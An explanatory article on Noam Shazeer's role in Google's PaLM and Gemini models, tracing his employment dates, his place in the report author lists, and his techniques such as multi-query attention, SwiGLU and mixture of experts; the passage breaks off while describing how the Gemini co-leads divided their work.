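# Noam Shazeer's part in Google's PaLM and Gemini models

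## Who Noam Shazeer is and when he worked at Google

Noam Shazeer is an American software engineer and AI researcher, best known as one of the inventors of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. He worked at Google for most of the years between 2000 and 2026. He is a named author of PaLM, a language model Google announced in April 2022, and from August 2024 he was one of three technical leads of Gemini, the family of models that replaced PaLM. In June 2026 he announced he would leave for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

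It is harder to determine how much Shazeer contributed to PaLM and Gemini, because the PaLM paper has dozens of authors and the later papers on Gemini have thousands. The dates also matter, because Shazeer was running his own company when PaLM came out and was still running it when Google released the first two generations of Gemini.

### The terms and the models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or fragment of a word. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. In an interview for The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Shazeer called predicting the next token "the perfect research problem" because it is simple to state, training text is plentiful, and a program that did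 it really well could do almost anything else.

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Shazeer and seven co-authors, introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks, known as LSTMs, read text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer relies instead on attention, a step in which the model weighs earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one. Its advantage came partly from how it uses hardware. Shazeer told The Batch that modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. A chip multiplying one vector by a matrix of parameters, he said, spends 99 percent of its time fetching the matrix from memory. A transformer can process a whole training sequence at once, so each fetch serves many tokens.

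Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means adapting it with much smaller amounts of chosen data. Shazeer worked on LaMDA, a Google model for conversation. Google pre-trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words, then fine-tuned it on a small set of annotated examples to make its answers safer and better grounded in fact, according to the abstract on his Google Research staff page, *Noam Shazeer*.

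A technical report is a developer's own paper on a model, in which the developer chooses what to disclose. It usually lists everyone who worked on the model as an author.

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) has 540 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced it in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* on Google's research blog on 4 April 2022. Google had trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU chips, the largest such configuration until then. PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. Given eight worked examples, it solved 58% of the problems in a set of school mathematics questions, against a previous best of 55%. Narang and Chowdhery attributed the achievement to scale and efficiency, and described the underlying design, the transformer, then five years old, as a "well-studied, well-established recipe".

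Gemini is a family of models that handle text, images, audio and video. Google first released it in December 2023 and has numbered the generations since. Most generations come in several sizes, including Pro, a larger version, and Flash, a smaller and faster one.

### Google, 2000 to 2021

Shazeer joined Google at the end of 2000, after dropping out of graduate study at Berkeley. He recalled in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that the company gave every new employee a mentor, and that his was Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist and led Gemini with him. By 2001 Shazeer had built a spelling corrector for search queries. It used an older, statistical kind of language model that was small enough to fit in one machine's memory.

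By his own account, Shazeer's first stay at Google, from 2000 to 2021, had a gap in it. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he left "for a few years", came back for a lunch in 2012, happened to sit beside Dean and the early members of Google Brain (the company's deep learning group), and joined them. "I seem to join Google every 12 years," he said, counting 2000, 2012 and 2024. Short biographies tend to leave out the gap, as does his LinkedIn profile, according to the dates 9to5Google reported. The gap does not affect PaLM or Gemini, which both came much later, but it means that his work on neural networks at Google started in 2012, five years before the transformer paper.

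Shazeer did not start the chatbot project that led to his departure. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented the chatbot as Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. The paper's first author is Daniel De Freitas, who published under the surname Adiwardana. Shazeer is not among the eleven authors, but he appears in the acknowledgements for commenting on drafts and helping with the project.

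Adiwardana and colleagues tested Meena by having paid raters judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaging the two percentages. People scored 86%, the full version of Meena 79%, and the best of the existing chatbots 56%. The better a version of Meena predicted its test text, the higher it tended to score, and the relationship was close. This suggested that improving prediction, in practice by using a bigger model and more data, would also improve conversation.

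In a conversation with the investor Sarah Wang, *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer said that De Freitas had built Meena in 2019 or 2020 as a "20% project", Google's name for work outside one's main job, and had then called him in. "We got it on giant models," Shazeer recalled, and it spread fast inside the company. Because De Freitas started Meena and Shazeer joined later, the usual statement that they built it together is a little imprecise. They went on to champion a larger successor. That work became LaMDA, and CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, relying on the news site TechCrunch, credits Shazeer with leading the team that built it.

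Google would not release the chatbot. The pair had wanted to demonstrate it publicly and add it to Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, according to Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Executives reportedly answered that it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* also reports that the two researchers pushed, management stalled, and they quit. Shazeer told Wang that he left because there is "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He said he had also come to think that the biggest improvement left was scale, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on a language model until someone had shown a hugely valuable use for one.

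MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal* dates Shazeer's departure from Google to October 2021, when he was a principal software engineer. He and De Freitas then founded Character.AI, whose users talk with chatbots that play real or invented characters. Fortune (2026) puts the founding in 2021 and CRN in 2022. The earlier year fits better with Shazeer's remark in August 2024 that he was proud of what the company had built "over the last 3 years". The service opened to the public in September 2022. Character.AI trained its own language models, which Google later licensed.

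### The deal of August 2024

On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced an agreement with Google. According to the Reuters report *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024), Shazeer and De Freitas rejoined Google, and Character.AI received additional funding of an undisclosed amount. Google also received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology, which meant that Character.AI could still use the technology and license it to others. Google's spokesperson called Shazeer "a preeminent researcher in machine learning" and said that he was joining the research team of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, with "a small number of his colleagues". Neither that statement nor Shazeer's own mentioned Gemini, and CRN noted that Google did not elaborate on the two founders' new roles. Shazeer was appointed a Gemini lead later that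 month.

The $2.7 billion figure for Google's deal with Character.AI comes from the Wall Street Journal. In the passage that OODA Loop reproduces, the newspaper gives the figure as approximate and attributes it to "people with knowledge of the deal". Almost two years later, Reuters still wrote "reportedly" in Dey and Cai's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026), while Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) gave "more than $2 billion". Bloomberg Tax's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal (3)* (2024) reported that part of the money went to Character.AI's investors, whose shares the deal bought out.

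The number of people who moved to Google also comes from press reports. BTW Media's *Google hires Character.AI talent and signs licensing agreement* puts it at about 30 researchers. Capital Brief, citing a Financial Times interview with Dominic Perella, the lawyer who became Character.AI's interim chief executive, gives 20% of the staff. The two figures are consistent if the company had roughly 150 employees. Character.AI remained a separate business, but it stopped competing to build the most advanced models, which Perella said had become "insanely expensive" to train.

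Google's payment was officially for a licence, but the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by OODA Loop, reported that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for it. Quartz (2026) says that the arrangement required him to come back. Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection makes this easier to believe. Cai recalls that Microsoft had paid $650 million that March to take on Inflection's co-founders and dozens of its staff. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion from investors, while Character.AI had raised $193 million. If the reported figure is right, Google paid about four times as much as Microsoft for a company that had raised about a seventh as much. That is decent evidence of what Google's management expected from Shazeer and his team, but not of what he had done for Gemini, which did not exist when he left Google.

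### His employment beside the release dates

The table lists the month Google first announced or released each model and Shazeer's position at the time. For Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3, this is the month the first version appeared, and some of those first versions were previews.

| Model | First announced or released | Where Shazeer was |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | Character.AI |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Character.AI |
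| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Character.AI |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Google, four months after his return |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | Google |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Google |
| Gemini 3.5 | Pro version still unreleased on 23 July 2026 | Google until mid-2026; announced his departure on 17 June |

Three of the seven, PaLM, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, came out while he was away. PaLM appeared about six months after he left. A model of that size takes many months to design and train, so work he did before October 2021 could well have gone into it, and Google's announcement thanks him as a member of the PaLM team. LaMDA is a similar case, since Google Research dates the paper to 2022, after he had left. Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 came out more than two years after his departure, and he spent that time running a competitor. Any contribution he made to those two models must have come through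 methods he had published or left behind.

Shazeer had only four months to influence Gemini 2.0, and much of it may have been fixed before he arrived. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 fall entirely within his second stay at Google, while Gemini 3.5 overlaps the end of it. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) described the Pro version of Gemini 3.5 as months behind schedule on 23 July, five weeks after he had announced his move, and Dey and Cai could not establish when he would leave. Whatever his position when it was released, he was a technical lead for much of the time Google was developing it.

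## What the author lists of PaLM and the Gemini reports show

Shazeer's employment dates show when he could have worked on each model. The list of names in each technical report is the closest thing to a formal record of whether he did. Google changed the format of that list several times, so his name is more informative in some reports than in others.

### PaLM

The PaLM paper has 67 authors, and Shazeer is the 18th. The bibliography of *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, lists all 67 in order. The list, which is not alphabetical, begins with Aakanksha Chowdhery, Sharan Narang and Jacob Devlin, and ends with Kathy Meier-Hellstern, Douglas Eck, Jeff Dean, Slav Petrov and Noah Fiedel.

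Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and the senior people who oversaw it last, with no settled rule for the middle. PaLM's author list seems to follow that custom at both ends. Its first two authors, Narang and Chowdhery, wrote Google's announcement of the model, where they thank the last five authors as "advisors". They thank the 60 people in between, including Shazeer, as the PaLM team, listing them in the same order as the paper.

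So Google counted Shazeer as a member of the team, not an adviser. He was senior enough that, if he had only given advice, he could have had the same credit as Dean. This suggests that he did some of the work himself, although an acknowledgements paragraph is weak evidence for it. His being listed 18th does not show that he did more than people listed after him, because nothing in the announcement explains how the authors ordered the middle of the list.

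Google is unlikely to have added Shazeer's name as a courtesy to an inventor of the transformer, because none of the seven people who wrote the 2017 transformer paper with him is an author of PaLM. Building something that PaLM used was evidently not enough to make a person an author either, since Narang and Chowdhery thank eight teams whose tools or infrastructure PaLM relied on without naming their members. One of these teams was behind Borg, the system that shares out work among Google's machines.

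This account is based on the order of names and Google's announcement, not on the PaLM paper's notes on contributions. It does not attribute any particular task on the model to Shazeer.

### Why his name appears after he had left

The six months between Shazeer's departure and the PaLM paper are a normal delay for a large model, and the LaMDA paper is another example of such a delay. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists Shazeer fourth of 60 authors. It came out in January 2022, three months after he and Daniel De Freitas had left Google. Only their two names are marked with an asterisk, which leads to the footnote "Work done while at Google."

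Several slow steps came between the early work on LaMDA and the paper's publication. Pre-training the largest version took almost 58 days on 1,024 chips. Paid workers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and others rated whether its replies made sense, fitted the context and were interesting. The team fine-tuned the model on those ratings, tested it and wrote the paper. The writing continued after Shazeer left, since the bibliography includes a December 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind.

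There is a similar clue for PaLM. Narang and Chowdhery compare its scores with those of Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, whose paper dates from March 2022. Some of the comparison or writing must therefore have happened about five months after Shazeer left. Any contribution he made to PaLM almost certainly came earlier in the project.

Shazeer is listed fourth on the LaMDA paper. He is the only one of its first five authors who had not also co-written the 2020 paper on Meena, which fits what he has said about joining the LaMDA project late. The other four are Romal Thoppilan, De Freitas, Jamie Hall and Apoorv Kulshreshtha. Shazeer's position in the list is compatible with CRN's statement that he led the LaMDA team, but does not establish it.

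PaLM lists Shazeer as an author but not De Freitas, his closest collaborator, who worked with him on LaMDA. Shazeer therefore seems to have had a part in PaLM itself, rather than being listed only because of his work on LaMDA.

### Gemini 1.0

For the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, Google stopped giving meaning to the order of names. The report, *Gemini*, is credited to "Gemini Team, Google" on the first page and lists individuals by role at the back, with a definition of each role.

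| Role | Definition, in brief | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall technical lead | Responsible for the technical direction of the whole Gemini effort | Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals |
| Overall post-training lead | Responsible for the technical direction of the training that follows pre-training | Slav Petrov |
| Program lead | Responsible for the organisational side of the effort | Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu |
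| Lead | Responsible for a sub-team throughout the project | Rohan Anil and Sebastian Borgeaud (text), among others |
| Core contributor | Had significant impact throughout the project | Aakanksha Chowdhery, Jacob Devlin and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, among others |
| Contributor | Contributed, but was only partly involved | Denny Zhou, among others |

Google also named separate leads for the Gemini app, the chatbot that runs on these models. Within each role, Google treats all contributions as equal and lists the names in random order. This equality can only be a convention, since there are several hundred core contributors. Readers can still learn much more from this format than from PaLM's list, because it distinguishes people who led a part of the work throughout from those who helped for a while.

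Shazeer is not in any category of the report's author list. The acknowledgements name more than a hundred other people, but not him. Google has since revised the report, and the new version still doesn't list him. His absence is to be expected, since he was at Character.AI at the time.

Shazeer is not listed as a contributor to Gemini 1.0, but the models use multi-query attention, a technique he published in 2019. The report cites him for it when describing their design.

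In August 2024, Shazeer joined Dean and Vinyals as an overall technical lead. Under the definition Google wrote for the 2023 project, overall technical leads are responsible for technical direction, while program leads handle organisation. The definition does not imply that a technical lead personally designed or programmed any particular part of a model. It was written when two people shared the role, so it may not describe exactly how three people divided the work.

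### Gemini 2.5

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the next generations, lists Shazeer and De Freitas as contributors. The report is dated 17 June 2025, and Google posted it to a public archive of research papers that July. By then Shazeer had been a technical lead for about ten months.

The later report lists everyone under the single heading "Contributors", without the categories Google used in 2023. Dean, Vinyals, Hassabis and Brin are not distinguished from anyone else. A closing note describes the effort as the work of more than 3,000 people, including researchers, engineers and operations staff. If Google had kept the earlier format, Shazeer would presumably have appeared beside Dean and Vinyals, but this list does not show that he was one of the project's three technical leads.

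The list has 3,295 names, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. That is about 49 times as many as PaLM's list. The number of people may be slightly lower, because the list seems to include at least one researcher twice, as AJ Piergiovanni and AJ Pierigiovanni.

The order of names is not entirely random, although the closing note also describes it that way. The machine learning researcher David Ha noticed that the first initials of the first 43 contributors spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash," so someone must have picked those 43 for their first names. Gheorghe Comanici heads the list because the message begins with a G, and he therefore appears as first author when other papers cite the report. Shazeer's name comes after the message, between those of Stephen Roller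 and Todor Davchev. It is well ahead of Dean's and Vinyals', but that has no significance because this part of the list is shuffled.

The report also has a single author list for four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, and the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Shazeer's name on that list therefore does not show whether he contributed to Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 or both. It does show that Google counted him among the people who worked on this group of models, which it did not do for Gemini 1.0.

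### Gemini 3 and later models

Unlike the earlier reports, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists no authors or contributors. A model card is a short document on how a model works, how it performed in tests and what its limitations are. This eight-page card came out with the model in November 2025. Google DeepMind also published a separate safety document, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and issued another card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), with its next large model.

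A Gemini model can have both a model card and a signed report, as Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for models from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4 Argon, whose card dates from October 2026. For Gemini 3, however, Google appears to have published no signed technical report. The Gemini 3 card has no bibliography, and the links for the research it cites lead to the reference pages of the Gemini 2.5 report. They would probably have led to a full Gemini 3 report if one had existed at the time.

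The change matters for judging Shazeer's part because Gemini 3 Pro falls more fully within his time as technical lead than any earlier model in the series. According to the card, the model is not a modified version of a previous one, and its knowledge extends to January 2025. Google must therefore have still been gathering training data for it at least five months after his return, and it released the model ten months after that January cutoff. A contributor list like those from 2023 would have recorded his responsibility for the model and named the people who led its separate parts.

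The Gemini 3 Pro model card names Shazeer only in a citation. It describes the model as a mixture of experts, a design that runs only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, and cites eight papers for that design, including one that Shazeer and his colleagues published in 2017.

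## Shazeer's techniques inside PaLM and Gemini

Google's descriptions of how its models work, some detailed and some only a sentence long, provide evidence of Shazeer's contribution that does not depend on author lists. One example is the 2017 paper that Google cites for Gemini 3 Pro. The PaLM and Gemini models are all transformers, a design he published with seven colleagues in 2017. Three of his other inventions each appear in at least one of these models.

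| Technique | PaLM | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (2019) | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Gated feed-forward layers (2020) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | No | Not stated | Yes |

"Not stated" means that Google's description of the architecture leaves the point open. The descriptions of Gemini are only a few paragraphs long.

A model can use a published method without its inventor's help, so a "yes" in the table is evidence that Shazeer influenced the model, not that he worked on it.

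### Multi-query attention

An attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. A transformer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values.

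The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of recomputing them. In training, the chip loads them once for all positions, but in generation it has to reload all of them from memory for every token it produces.

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, a paper he wrote alone, worked out how much this costs. With ordinary attention, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic during generation grows as

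n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d is the number of values that represent each token, and b is the number of texts the chip handles at once. A bigger batch shrinks the second term. It does nothing for the first, because every text has its own keys and values. Once n is close to d the ratio approaches 1, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

Shazeer's solution kept separate queries for each head but made all heads share one set of keys and values. With h heads, this reduces the n/d term to n/(dh).

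Shazeer tested this on a translation model with 211 million parameters and eight heads, widening other layers to keep the total number of parameters the same. The time per generated token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training time hardly changed. Translation quality on the development set fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Cutting the model down to one ordinary head gave 25.8, so keeping the eight separate queries mattered.

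PaLM is more than 2,500 times as large as that test model, and the saving can be worked out from its dimensions. The memory that each token of text takes up is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, give the sizes for PaLM 540B: 118 layers and 48 heads of size 256, with multi-query attention. At two bytes per number, the sums are:

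- **Ordinary attention:** 2 × 118 × 48 × 256 × 2 = 5,799,936 bytes, or about 5.8 MB per token.
- **One shared head:** 2 × 118 × 1 × 256 × 2 = 120,832 bytes, or about 0.12 MB per token.

The stored keys and values for a text of 2,048 tokens would therefore take up about 11.9 GB with ordinary attention and 0.25 GB with a shared head. For 512 such texts at once, the totals are 6.1 TB and 0.13 TB. PaLM's parameters take up about 1.1 TB at the same precision, so with ordinary attention the stored keys and values would have been several times larger than the model. Pope and colleagues give 3 TB for ordinary attention, about half the total above. Their number fits heads of size 128, which they used in their comparison model to keep the number of attention parameters constant.

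They then measured how long a text each version could handle on 64 chips, with 30% of the memory set aside for keys and values. For 512 texts at once, the limit was 330 tokens with ordinary attention and 10,700 with multi-query attention, about 32 times as many.

Shazeer's method produced that gain only when combined with a different way of dividing attention among chips. The usual way is to give each chip its own heads. When all heads share one set of keys and values, every chip then needs a full copy of that set, and the saving disappears. Divided this way, the multi-query model could handle only 165 tokens, half as many as the ordinary one, because its single shared head was twice the size. Pope and colleagues got the 32-fold improvement by giving each chip the keys and values of only some of the texts. Seven of their paper's ten authors also co-wrote the PaLM paper, but Shazeer was not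 one of the ten.

The speed gain from multi-query attention also depends on the length of the text. With short texts, the feed-forward layers take almost all the time, and Pope and colleagues saw no noticeable advantage in a benchmark with 60 tokens of input and 20 of output. The technique helps with long documents and long conversations.

Google probably used multi-query attention in Gemini 1.0 to handle long texts as well. *Gemini* describes transformer decoders (the text-generating half of the original design) trained to support a context of 32,000 tokens, and gives multi-query attention as an example of the efficient attention they use. Google did not disclose the models' dimensions, but at PaLM's dimensions, one text of 32,768 tokens would need about 190 GB of memory with ordinary attention and 4 GB with a shared head. Each chip in the PaLM experiments had about 34 GB.

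Google mentions multi-query attention only as an example, so it isn't clear whether all three sizes of Gemini 1.0 used it in its original form. *GQA* (2023) had already generalised it by letting groups of heads share keys and values, so a developer could choose a number of sets between one and 48.

Shazeer was at Character.AI when the Gemini 1.0 team used the method, but he was on the PaLM team. As the method's inventor, he was an obvious person to bring it into PaLM, though another team member could equally have taken it from his paper.

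### Gated feed-forward layers

Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer that follows it works on each token separately, and most of a large dense model's parameters are in these layers. In the standard version, the layer multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W₁, replaces every negative number in the result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

FFN(x) = max(xW₁, 0)W₂

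Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, again as sole author, replaced the first half of this with a product of two branches. The version that PaLM uses, SwiGLU, is

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂

The layer multiplies x by two different matrices, W and V, and passes the first result through Swish, which multiplies each number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Large positive numbers pass through nearly unchanged, and large negative ones end up close to zero. The layer then multiplies the two results entry by entry, an operation written ⊙, so the first acts as a gate that scales each entry of the second up or down depending on the token.

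Shazeer credits the gated linear unit to Yann Dauphin and colleagues, who introduced it in 2016 with a different gating function and used it in another kind of network. Shazeer put it in the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried several functions in place of theirs.

The gated layer has three matrices instead of the standard two, so Shazeer cut its inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. He trained eight versions of T5, an earlier Google model he had helped develop, to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives the log-perplexity of five of them on held-out text. Log-perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

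| Feed-forward layer | Log-perplexity after full training |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.677 |
| Swish without a gate | 1.683 |
| Two branches multiplied, no other function | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |
| GEGLU, which uses a similar smooth function | 1.633 |

Swish alone did not help, and multiplying two branches without Swish produced most of the improvement. The result is unlikely to be due to chance. When Shazeer trained each version four times for a shorter period, SwiGLU averaged 1.944 and the standard layer 1.997, while repeat runs of the same design differed by about 0.01 or less.

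The evidence is weaker on language tasks. SwiGLU raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 72.76 to 74.56, which is several times the typical variation between runs. On a question-answering test, it raised exact matches from 83.18% to 83.42%, which is within that variation. Shazeer called these results noisy. He offered no theory of why the layers work and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons for their success as poorly understood.

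*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that PaLM adopted SwiGLU, as did Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. PaLM's size is consistent with this. According to Pope and colleagues, each token's vector has 18,432 entries and the feed-forward layer is 73,728 wide, so a matrix connecting them has about 1.36 billion parameters. Three such matrices per layer, as SwiGLU requires, come to 481 billion parameters across 118 layers. The attention layers add about 55 billion, for a total of 536 billion, close to the advertised 540 billion. With two matrices per layer, the total would be 375 billion.

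The same dimensions show that PaLM's designers kept the feed-forward layer at the customary four times the width of the token vector. Shazeer's tests had cut that layer's width by a third to offset the parameters added by the gate's extra matrix. In PaLM, the extra matrices account for about 160 billion parameters across all its layers.

Google, like Meta and Alibaba, needed only the paper to use the layer. PaLM also runs its attention and feed-forward layers side by side instead of one after the other, a change that did not come from Shazeer. Pope and colleagues credit it to Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, the developers of the open model GPT-J. In Pope and colleagues' tests, going back to the usual order made each step of generation take 14% longer.

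### Mixture of experts

In a dense model, every added parameter means more arithmetic for every token. A mixture of experts can add parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic, because it runs only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues first made this work at very large scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017).

Shazeer is the first of the paper's seven authors, followed by Azalia Mirhoseini, Krzysztof Maziarz, Andy Davis, Quoc Le, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean. A footnote lists Mirhoseini and Maziarz as equally major contributors. The seven trace the basic idea to papers from 1991 and 1994, the first of which Hinton co-wrote. Their advance was a layer with thousands of experts, almost all of them inactive at any moment.

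The output y of the layer for an input x is

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that a small gating network gives it. Wherever the weight is zero, the system can skip that expert. The gate produces its weights in the following steps:

1. It multiplies x by a trained matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It adds random noise to each score, in an amount that a second trained matrix controls.
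3. It keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to minus infinity.
4. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero.

The main difficulty is that such a gate tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the gate scores it higher and sends it still more. Shazeer and colleagues countered this by adding two penalties to the training loss. One grows when the total weights the gate assigns to the experts are uneven, and the other when the experts receive uneven numbers of tokens. In a test with 256 experts and no penalties, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load. With both penalties at a moderate setting, it had 1.14 times the average, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

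"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" tested layers with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. On the largest body of text, the model with 65,536 experts did best, with perplexity 39% lower than that of an ordinary model using the same amount of computation. Results were worse with 131,072 experts, possibly because each expert saw too little of the data.

The 2017 paper put the experts between layers of LSTMs, an older type of language network, so later work had to apply the method to transformers. In 2018, Shazeer and other colleagues added expert layers to a transformer in a software library, but published no language results with them. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which lists Shazeer eighth of nine authors, then used the combination to translate from 100 languages into English.

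Lepikhin and colleagues replaced every other feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts and sent each token to at most two experts. They also capped the number of tokens each expert could accept, and a token skipped the layer if both of its experts were full. Their largest model had 600 billion parameters and took four days to train on 2,048 chip cores. It translated better than their best dense model, which had 2.3 billion parameters and needed about ten times as much computing time.

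The next simplification was to send each token to just one expert, although Shazeer and his co-authors had conjectured in 2017 that a gate must compare at least two in order to learn. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer tested single-expert routing in *Switch Transformers* (2021) and found that it preserved quality and reduced both computation and communication between chips. Their models reached a given quality up to seven times sooner than T5 models that did the same amount of computation. The largest had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts. Three of the paper's four main designs also used GEGLU, the gated layer from Shazeer's 2020 paper. Fedus and Zoph share the main credit for the work as equal contributors.

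Better prediction did not always lead to better results on harder tasks. A partly trained version with 395 billion parameters scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, while the much smaller dense T5, trained on about twice as much text, scored 89.3. The larger model's training was also sometimes unstable.

PaLM is a dense model, so it has no mixture-of-experts layers, even though Google had trained a sparse model with three times as many parameters more than a year before announcing PaLM and one of the method's leading advocates was on the team. Google's reasons can only be guessed at. Fedus and colleagues had listed complexity, unstable training, communication overhead and the great success of dense models as obstacles to wider use of sparse ones, and any of these may have influenced the decision. After PaLM was finished, Pope and colleagues wrote that the amount of arithmetic can limit how fast dense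 models run, and they listed mixtures of experts among the promising remedies, citing the 2017 paper.

Google does not mention experts in its description of Gemini 1.0's architecture, but the model did benefit from related work. GShard was also a tool for automatically dividing a model among many chips. *Gemini* reports that Google divided each training step with GSPMD, a later system for the same job. Shazeer and seven of his eight GShard co-authors were among the 16 people who wrote the GSPMD paper.

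Google switched Gemini to a sparse model with version 1.5. Google (2024) told developers on 15 February that it used a mixture of experts to improve efficiency. Shazeer returned almost six months later, so his appointment as technical lead cannot explain the switch.

Gemini 2.5 kept the design. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google calls the models sparse mixture-of-experts transformers and cites eight works on the method. Shazeer co-wrote at least three: the 2017 paper, GShard and Switch Transformers. The others include work by outside groups, such as the French company Mistral's paper on its own sparse model, so by 2025 research on the method extended well beyond him and his colleagues. Google does not say how many experts Gemini 2.5 has or how many run for each token.

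*Gemini 2.5* reports progress on the instability that had troubled earlier sparse models, and cites GShard and Switch Transformers as examples of the problem. According to the report, greater stability in training considerably improved the models' performance straight after pre-training, and changes to the architecture also contributed to their lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google made at least some of this progress while Shazeer, who had worked on sparse models for years, was a technical lead, but the report does not link any of the changes to particular people.

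## His job as Gemini co-technical lead, 2024 to 2026

Google has disclosed too little about the design of its models after Gemini 2.5 for Shazeer's techniques to be traced through them. The evidence about the period when he helped to lead the project is mostly what he, his colleagues and the press have said about his job.

### The appointment

Within three weeks of Shazeer's return in August 2024, Google told its staff in a memo that he would be a technical lead on Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. The technology news site The Information reported the memo first, and Cai (2024) covered it for Reuters in *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models*. Cai attributes the memo only to "the company" and doesn't quote it, but he does quote Shazeer's emailed reply, in which Shazeer called Gemini's staff "the best team on earth building the most valuable technology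 on earth". CRN's *Google Puts Character.AI Co-founder On Gemini* (2024), relaying The Information's report, adds only that he would work with Dean and Vinyals to improve Gemini.

Shazeer's staff page at Google Research described him as "currently co-Tech-Lead for Gemini". Schoon reported in *Gemini's co-lead is leaving Google to join OpenAI* (2026) that Shazeer's LinkedIn profile listed him as a vice president of engineering from August 2024. He had left Google in 2021 as a principal software engineer, so he returned at a higher rank. Constantin noted in *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026) that Dean's profile read "Gemini overall co-technical lead". This nearly matches the title in Google's 2023 report, which suggests that Shazeer joined an existing post.

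### How the leads divided the work

The best account of who did what comes from an interview in May 2026, on the day Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind spoke with the three technical leads and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, for Google for Developers. *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026) is an edited transcript from The Transcript Desk, an outside publisher, and its speaker labels are unreliable. The labels attribute the same joke about having twins to Vinyals at the start and to Shazeer a few minutes later.

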